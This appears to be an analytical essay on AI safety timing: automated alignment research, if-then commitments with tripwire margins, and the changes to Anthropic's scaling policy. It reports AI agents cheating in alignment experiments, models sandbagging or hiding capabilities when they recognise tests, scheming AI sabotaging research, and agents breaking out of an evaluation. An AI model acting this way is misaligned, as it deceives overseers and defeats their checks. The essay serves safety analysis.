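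For software like this, the lead time has fallen from years to something much shorter. It has fallen far less for AI that acts in the world, because modelling the world and defining safety are also slow. If a ten-year project would have needed four years for proofs and six for those other parts, instant proofs would still leave six years of work. AI may speed up the other parts too, but a proof checker can't detect whether a model of the world leaves out something important, and manipulation, unlike a memory error, is very hard to define.

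Verified code also has to replace the code that people already use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends concrete plans for making that switch, and lower-risk projects on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. It also recommends other defences that can cover larger programs and reliably deliver results sooner.

The most useful application in the next year or two may be to the software that AI companies use to isolate and protect their models. This would bring the companies closer to Hobbhahn's security goal and would be worth doing no matter when advanced AI arrives. It would not protect them from stolen passwords, careless staff or incorrect requirements.

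The table below rates the six agendas on the four kinds of dependence. The lead times are rough judgments and assume that people still do most of the work.

| Agenda | Lead time | Need for gradual progress | Reliance on language models | Harm if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Weeks to months for each test | High: fast progress makes tests obsolete before they are ready | Low for tests of behaviour, higher if testers read the reasoning | False reassurance from models that recognise tests |
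| Readable reasoning | Almost none, because it already exists | Moderate: stronger models may need to write less down | Very high: the AI must think in text | Companies may trust the text after it stops being accurate |
| Interpretability | Months for probes, many years for a full explanation | Moderate: researchers must recheck their tools on each model | Moderate: much would carry over to other neural networks | Small, unless people trust a tool that has stopped working |
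| Scalable oversight | Years | High: each model must be close enough to the next to supervise it | Moderate: the AI must argue in a form people understand | Better training could bring dangerous AI forward |
| Theories of agency | Unknown, possibly decades | Low | Very low | Mostly the researchers' time, if AI comes early |
| Formal guarantees | Months for small programs, years for AI acting in the world | Low | Low: a proof stays valid whatever wrote it | Small for software, which is worth securing anyway |

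## Can alignment research be left to AI systems?

Every agenda for technical alignment research would take less time if AI systems did most of the work, and leading AI companies plan to rely on them for this. People would give AI systems more of the research as the systems improve, eventually including problems that people cannot solve themselves, such as how to align superintelligence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this plan might work before criticising it. A company builds an AI agent that can run alignment experiments, and confirms that it isn't scheming. Many copies of the agent then work with people to align a slightly more capable successor, and together they estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If that chance is low enough, the successor helps align the next model. People do less in each round, and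 hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task. Each agent must be only slightly more capable than the last, because otherwise aligning it may be too hard for its predecessor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for building an automated AI researcher. In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the company's most urgent task as building such a system and working with it on alignment, while finding ways for people to stay involved. The system could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

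OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But people still provided most of the direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

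In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include AI. In the same update, the company retired its main alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. It still has dated goals for security, preventing misuse, policy and monitoring its own AI development, but none specifically for alignment.

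Neither company claims to have a solution. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise superintelligence. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine Claudes reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of work in total and cost about $18,000.

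Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas they had not worked on. But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in August on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Teams of five AI agents worked on one failure at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models.

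Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

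A further test was closer to the companies' plan because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, while the version of Opus that Anthropic released had closed 72%. The result is impressive, but the test covered only these ten failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extended training on other tasks.

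Some agents cheated. In April, one had the strong model ignore its teacher and choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. In August, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning. That safeguard may not last, since Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning.

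Both experiments used problems with a clear score. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) calls this empirical research and distinguishes it from two other types. Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it, while direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so companies will automate it anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress.

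AI's judgment about what to try next seems to be improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that Claude's judgment is better than the researchers' overall.

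### The arithmetic of the window

The amount of research that AI can do before it is beyond human correction is roughly the number of AI researchers multiplied by their speed and by the time available. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, each five times as fast as a person. They would do 100,000 years' worth of human research in two years, but only 12,500 years' worth in three months.

The plan depends much more on takeoff speed, which determines how long the window lasts, than on timelines, which determine when it opens. A company might have more chips in 2040 than in 2027, and so more AI researchers, but in either year a three-month window would allow an eighth as much work as a two-year window.

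Even 12,500 years of research is a lot. A fast takeoff might also be fast because AI researchers work more quickly, and if they worked eight times as fast, they would make up for a window an eighth as long. But AI doesn't speed up all research. A project might take people a year, with ten months of thinking and coding and two months of waiting for training runs to finish and for people to check the results. If AI did the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project would take three months, and at a hundred times as fast, it would still take just over two.

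A three-month window therefore has room for only one round of such projects, though thousands could run side by side. A two-year window has room for eight rounds at the lower speed and eleven at the higher one. If a solution takes five rounds, each building on the one before, only the two-year window is long enough. Both companies expect limits of this kind. OpenAI predicts that the tasks AI is worst at will become the important bottlenecks, and Anthropic expects human review to hold up development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

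AI may also learn to do alignment research too late. A comment on philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can ultimately measure capabilities objectively, such as by revenue, whereas alignment rests on human judgment that may be faulty. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate. If AI became able to do conceptual alignment research six months later than capabilities research, the delay would use up a quarter of a two-year window and all of a three-month one.

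### What people should do first

If AI will do much of the research later, people need to decide what to do in the meantime. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord offered a general answer. He argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help, so detailed work done early is often wasted. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

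Other work is more valuable if done early. Correcting a field's direction does more good before people have done much work in the wrong direction. Training is useful in all the years that follow, and an hour of building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord was less certain about what he called serial depth, the idea that some research has stages that must be done in order. He advised putting more effort into direction, training and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks after that.

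That decade has passed. When Ord was writing, surveyed experts thought human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. It now seems much closer, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to put off detailed research. Automation is a new reason to put it off, because AI may soon do the same work for much less money. Automation also makes serial depth more important, since thousands of extra workers can't shorten a series of experiments that must be run in order.

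In early 2025 the researcher Daniel Paleka advised people in AI safety to postpone large engineering projects unless they had a clear reason to do them now. If the time needed for coding halves every year, a project that takes a year of engineering today will take three months when started two years from now. Similarly, a space probe launched in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025 because propulsion will have improved. Paleka reviewed the papers he had worked on in 2024 and concluded that half were mistimed.

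His forecast about coding has held up well. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. But the comparison with space travel is misleading in one respect, because researchers can adopt better tools halfway through a project, whereas a probe can't be given a new engine in flight.

Suppose a project would take a team four years at today's speed, and the team's speed doubles every year. If the team starts now and keeps upgrading its tools, it will finish in about 23 months. If it waits two years, the project will take only nine months of work but finish ten months later. Waiting saves labour, which makes sense if the team has other useful work to do, but it is a bad idea for anything AI researchers would need at the start of a short window.

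Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people should still work on problems they have no hope of solving in time. AI could continue the work, and the better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI to pursue it. Without that groundwork, they would have to rely more on AI's judgment about what is worth studying. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations.

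Commenters on Nesov's post objected that company leaders may not spend computing power on a research direction they don't respect. Outside researchers could pursue it with publicly available models, but companies might keep their best models to themselves. Commenters also worried that a flawed agenda could mislead AI researchers, and that theory takes time away from more urgent safety work. One commenter guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful.

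The August experiment provides some evidence against Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas did not improve the results. However, all the agents had read the relevant literature, most of it written by people, and all could use a score to see which ideas worked. Nesov's argument is most plausible where there is no such score.

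People can follow both Paleka's and Nesov's advice by leaving most of the coding until later and spending the time working out what the problem is. David Africa similarly concludes that the field should stop funding extra capacity to carry out experiments and invest in researchers with good judgment instead. Africa doubts that within 18 months AI will be able to judge whether a mathematical definition captures the right concern. Africa's funding advice may go too far if it means hiring no one to run experiments, because many experienced researchers developed their judgment by running them.

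### Judging research by AI that people don't yet trust

Under the companies' plan, people would have to judge alignment research done by systems whose own alignment is uncertain. A scheming AI could sabotage the research, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could go catastrophically wrong even without sabotage.

Alignment research involves questions that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as what an honesty test on a weak model shows about a much stronger one. Because AI can learn to exploit reviewers' mistakes, the errors that remain in its work will be the ones reviewers are most likely to miss. AI may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

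Combining evidence from several studies is another problem, because they may all rely on the same wrong assumption. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and none of them works if it is wrong, that chance is at least 20%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but here people might discover it only after deploying a misaligned AI.

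Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate the rest. Anthropic's April experiment looked for ways for weak models to train strong ones. Anthropic chose this problem partly because a good method might also help people train AI on research questions that have no score. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm this has worked without being able to judge the answers to those questions.

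Researchers can get around this in part by using questions whose answers they already know, as in Barnes's debate experiments. For example, they could ask an AI to continue a real research project whose results were published after the AI's training data ends.

Supporters of the plan can also reply that people never have to judge superintelligence directly, only a model slightly stronger than the last. But the risk of a mistake grows with each handover. If each one independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is about 60%. Human researchers make mistakes too, and a company determined to build superintelligence would probably be safer with AI's help on alignment than without it. That is a good reason to use AI for alignment research, though not to trust its assessment that the next model is safe.

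The objection is therefore much stronger against letting AI decide whether a model is safe than against letting it run experiments that people can check. It is also more serious in a fast takeoff, because a company with two years can have several teams examine an important result, while one with three months and thousands of reports to read will be tempted to accept the AI's own summary.

### Preparing for a short or a long window

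Clear problem statements are useful in either case. A good one explains what would count as a solution, which approaches have failed and what evidence would show that a proposed solution is wrong. AI systems could start work on the problem immediately, and human researchers could use the statement if automation took longer than expected. Cotton-Barratt gives priority to specifying what AI should measure, since companies may automate experiments before they can automate the choice of what to test. One measure is not enough, since agents' methods in the August experiment generalised only when the agents had developed them against several benchmarks rather than one.

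Ways to check results should also be ready beforehand, since tests that take six months to build would come too late in a three-month window. People can practise reviewing AI's work too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers for AI-assisted reviewers to find. Companies could use this to learn how much work their staff can review before missing serious mistakes. They would have to repeat the exercise as models improved.

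AI systems doing alignment research need computing power, which companies also want for many other uses. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power it used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Alignment research would face the same competition just when AI had made capabilities research more productive than ever. A company could decide in advance to reserve a share of its computing power for alignment. Reserving 20% instead of 5% would run four times as many AI researchers, so even if the window were an eighth as long, they could do half as much research. If the window opened late, people could use the reserved computing power for ordinary safety experiments until then.

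Extra computing power does little to speed up a series of long experiments in which each depends on the last. People should start such experiments now, even if AI could later do the engineering more cheaply, unless they can count on a deliberate slowdown in AI development to give them more time.

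## Do if-then commitments avoid the need to forecast?

An AI company can promise to slow down once its models become dangerous without predicting when that will happen. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the company will delay releasing or developing it until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By then Anthropic had built its first safety policy on such commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

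Three months after the primer, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that could trigger a commitment. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one persuasion, and one automated AI research. He looked for capabilities that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage, require safeguards that are hard to provide, and might emerge fairly soon. So choosing tripwires still relies on a rough forecast, though only of which dangers might come first.

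### One tripwire from test to delay

Karnofsky's most detailed example is an AI that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The company first defines the dangerous capability, or tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise.

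Next the company needs a test. It could give amateurs a safe laboratory task about as hard as building a weapon and see whether those with the AI do better than those without it. Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that is practical to run. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but since no harder test is available, the company should act as if the model probably has it. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so in 2024 companies mostly used easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be near it or still a long way off.

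The easier tests can therefore serve as an earlier warning. Once a model passes them, the company acts as though the tripwire is near, which leaves a margin for further progress and for mistakes in testing.

The company must have two safeguards ready before a model crosses the tripwire. First, it must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, which it checks by having a separate team try. Second, it must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

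If either safeguard is missing, the company must not release or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can all accept this arrangement. Those who think it will arrive next year can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will take 50 years, or never happen, can expect to pay for little more than the tests. They still have to agree on what would be dangerous and which safeguards would be enough.

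### How early the warning must come

Karnofsky expected companies to keep forecasting. He thought one benefit of a commitment was that a company could predict when its models would reach the tripwire and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. Even a company that refused to predict a date would need to know how fast its models were improving to decide how low to set the warning level.

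Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards six months after that. The warning level must therefore be far enough below the dangerous level that models take more than nine months to get from one to the other.

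A capability that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(9/D) in nine months. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR used to estimate, the factor is about 2.4. If they double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, it is about 5.7. The table shows the implications if a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration.

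| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nine months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Highest safe warning level | 41 hours | 18 hours |
| Time from 41 hours to 100 hours | 9 months | 4.6 months |

A company that set its warning level at 41 hours, based on the older pace, would now have 4.6 months instead of nine before models reached 100 hours. If it found out three months late that a model had passed 41 hours, it would have about seven weeks to build safeguards that take six months. The best public models, at up to 27 hours, would not yet have triggered the warning. But at the current pace they would reach 100 hours in less than seven months, so the company should already have started building the safeguards.

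The pace can also change during those nine months. If AI sped up research enough to halve the doubling time again, to 1.8 months, capability would grow 32-fold, and the warning would have to come at about three hours. Even the present pace is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic has a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to a seven-month doubling time, that range gives 3.2-fold to 14-fold growth in nine months.

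An if-then commitment replaces a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive with a forecast of how much AI can improve in the next several months. The shorter forecast is usually easier, and a company can revise it after every test. But it is hardest to make during a fast takeoff, when a mistake would also matter most.

### Relying less on the forecast

A company that is sure to keep its promise to delay needs a much smaller margin and can rely on waiting instead of accurate forecasting. If it stops at the first warning and waits for the safeguards, the margin has to cover only the growth in the three months between tests, which is 1.8-fold at the current pace.

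However, a company that waits falls further behind its rivals when progress is faster. In the example, a company with its warning level at 41 hours might have to hold its models just below 100 hours for more than four months. A rival that kept going would improve 2.3-fold in that time. Karnofsky accepted that early voluntary commitments might include an escape clause for when a developer without such commitments is close to building more capable models. METR suggested wording that would require a company using the clause to state openly that its development was no longer safe. To decide when a rival is close enough to justify using the clause, a company needs another forecast, this time about a competitor whose work is largely secret.

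The company can also schedule tests by how much its models have grown rather than by the calendar. Anthropic's first policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The intended safety margin was sixfold, so that training could continue during the tests. Under this rule, faster growth brings more frequent tests, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build safeguards.

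Building more of the safeguards in advance reduces the margin a company needs. If only two months of work remained when the warning came, the company in the example would need a margin of 2.6 instead of 5.7. Karnofsky points out that many dangers require the same safeguards, especially strong protection of model weights. Preparing these early is therefore worthwhile even if the company has picked the wrong tripwire.

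### Why time horizon is only a stand-in

Time horizon is convenient for this calculation because its growth is unusually well measured, but it doesn't measure danger. The tasks come mostly from computing, and time horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that can do 100-hour programming tasks might be little help to a novice in a laboratory, or it might have become dangerous there long before it could do those tasks. To calculate a margin for the weapons tripwire, a company would need to know how fast models are getting better at helping novices in the laboratory. This is much harder to measure, because the best tests need human volunteers and weeks of laboratory work.

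The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this kind of problem. No AI score has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same increase in temperature.

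Measured time horizons are also less reliable than their trend. METR treats its estimates of how long people take on tasks as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these estimates and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But if the estimates were consistently too high or too low by about as much as individual people differ, models' time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That error would use up nearly all of a 2.4-fold margin. To cover both this error and nine months of growth at the current pace, a company would need a 13-fold margin, which would put its warning at a time horizon of less than eight hours.

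There is also evidence that benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a danger requires messy real-world work, a warning level based on benchmarks could be reached far too early. One false alarm is less harmful than a missed danger, but repeated false alarms would give a company a reason to raise the level, perhaps just before a real danger arrived.

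### Jumps between tests

The calculation assumes smooth growth, but capabilities jump with each new model. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon grew 2.4-fold between the two models, which would have taken nine months on the older trend. METR's estimate for the newer model is so uncertain that the true increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 13-fold.

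Testing a model several times during training would catch some jumps earlier. But thorough tests take time, partly because testers may have to train the model further to find out what it can do. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. A model can also become more capable after its test, when someone finds a better way to prompt it or gives it better tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends that experienced researchers work hard to get the best possible performance out of a model before judging it safe.

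Test results will often be ambiguous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule this out completely. A commitment therefore has to specify in advance what a company will do when the results are ambiguous, because a company in a hurry will otherwise be tempted to act as if the model had not crossed the threshold.

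### Models that recognise tests

A model that deliberately does badly on a test may not set off a warning. Models already behave differently when they detect a test, and one that could identify which results would delay its release might hide its capabilities. If it showed only half of its true time horizon, a 5.7-fold margin would shrink to 2.8-fold.

Testers have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote during tests. The review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work. The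 approach also works only while models' reasoning stays readable.

### Safeguards nobody knows how to build

If-then commitments are meant for dangers that need difficult safeguards, and some of those safeguards don't exist yet. When Karnofsky wrote, people could still trick commercial models into helping with nearly any task, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this by a particular date. If a model crossed the tripwire for automated AI research, the company might also need a reliable way to prevent or detect attempts by models to seek power against their developers' wishes. He thought it was unclear how or when that would be possible.

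The nine-month calculation assumed that safeguards take six months to build. If building them took two years, the margin at the current pace would have to be about 180-fold, and the warning for a danger at 100 hours would have to come at 33 minutes. If nobody knows how long building them will take, no margin is certain to be large enough, and the commitment becomes a promise to stop for an unknown length of time.

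A company can avoid making that promise by leaving the trigger undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy on capabilities that might pose serious risks but whose thresholds and required safeguards "are not clear at present". Anthropic committed to keep assessing these capabilities and to define the thresholds and safeguards later. It had good reason not to invent a threshold, but without one the commitment can't trigger any safeguards.

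Choosing where to set the trigger is hard when a long pause may follow. A late trigger lets a company wait for strong evidence of danger, but by then stopping will be much harder. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that human-level AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense. With an early trigger, a company gives up less by pausing but is more likely to stop something harmless.

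### Use inside a company before release

Testing a model just before release is too late for some dangers. Its weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, which is why Karnofsky's safeguards cover storage as well as release. For automated AI research, the danger comes mainly from the company's own use of the model. A leading company's top research teams had at most a few hundred people each in 2024, and Karnofsky estimated that an AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more people. The company might use such a model for months before offering it to anyone else. It therefore has to test the model before putting it to work, and preferably during training.

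A model crosses Karnofsky's AI research tripwire if it can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Outsiders can hardly check either condition without the company's help. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge how close the company is to the tripwire.

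Automated research shortens the doubling time, so it also affects every other commitment. A margin that was wide enough for biological or cyber dangers before a company automated its research may be far too narrow afterwards. The warning for automated research should therefore come especially early, and the company should recalculate all its other margins when it reaches that warning.

### Promises nobody made in 2020

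Companies wrote their first if-then commitments in 2023, when AI could already do things that would have alarmed many people a few years before. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had made such promises earlier. Its hypothetical 2020 list includes triggers such as deceptive behaviour, escape from containment in a toy example and some ability to act independently. AI has now met or nearly met all of these triggers. The post concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. It treats disputes over whether AI has definitely met each trigger as irrelevant, because companies should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous.

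This proposal needs no forecast because its triggers are past events. It also addresses a weakness of commitments that companies can rewrite, which is that people get used to each small step and never react to the total. The case for it has become stronger because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a real evaluation, not a toy example.

But triggers chosen early may be bad ones. In the primer, Karnofsky warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards people were working on could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. The trigger "some ability to act independently" now describes an ordinary coding assistant, so it would have stopped development without evidence that anything dangerous had happened. The list is also imaginary, and whoever writes it today knows what AI has done since 2020 and can choose triggers that AI has already met.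 Someone who thinks AI is safe could just as easily imagine a list of triggers that AI hasn't met.

Triggers that companies have published are a better guide. If a company drops a trigger after its models reach it, the company should have to explain what it has learned that shows the capability is less dangerous than it once thought. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to drop a trigger without such an explanation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky himself now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. But a company's finding a trigger inconvenient doesn't show that the trigger was badly chosen.

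### A blueprint for legislators

Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to particular developments. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a proposal by prominent academics for a "blueprint" that maps possible conditions to candidate policy responses. The conditions include demonstrated harms as well as capabilities. This makes the blueprint broader than Karnofsky's framework, which he considers a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. A government can reasonably wait for evidence of harm before responding to a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud, but not before responding to AI that could help someone start a pandemic.

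Like a company's commitment, the blueprint appeals to people with different forecasts, because its restrictions never take effect if dangerous capabilities never appear. But it is less binding, because a candidate response is only a suggestion until a legislature adopts it. Transformer warns that legislation could take another 24 months after AI crosses a tripwire. In that time, capability would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, if the danger came when AI could do 100-hour tasks, legislators would have had to start when it could do one-hour tasks, which happened around March 2025. A blueprint is useful against fast-moving dangers only if the law is already in place and takes effect automatically.

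Transformer distinguishes three ways to enforce commitments. Companies could make them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. It prefers the second option, which SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also took. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary promises, but that nobody yet knows enough to write specific tripwires into law.

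That compromise lets each company choose its own margin, and a company in a race has a reason to choose a small one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further, requiring signatories to build safety margins into their risk tiers, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A law could require companies to recalculate those margins after every test, using the latest measured pace of progress and their own record of how long safeguards take to build. Legislators would then not have to predict the pace themselves, and faster progress would lower the warning level without a new vote.

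## Did companies' safety commitments hold when progress sped up?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company framework built on if-then commitments, so it has the longest record. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

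Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, roughly the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's policy.

### How the promise to pause ended

The rules on testing loosened first. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

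The new version dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could calculate one with confidence, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. This gave testers time to do better work. But at the current pace, time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold in three.

This rewrite kept the central promise but widened the exception to it. A note in the 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

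The policy worked as intended at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required at the next level, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. This is good evidence that a trigger can make a company prepare. But the safeguards were nearly ready, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between breaking its promise and accepting a long delay.

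Those safeguards were less reliable than they seemed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months. A company can therefore break a safety commitment without knowing it.

The trigger for automated AI research was much harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

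Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason for abandoning a promise that was designed to avoid forecasts. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so the decision relied on a forecast about its rivals.

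### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Four main mechanisms replaced the old promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps all four.

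The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment, preventing misuse and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

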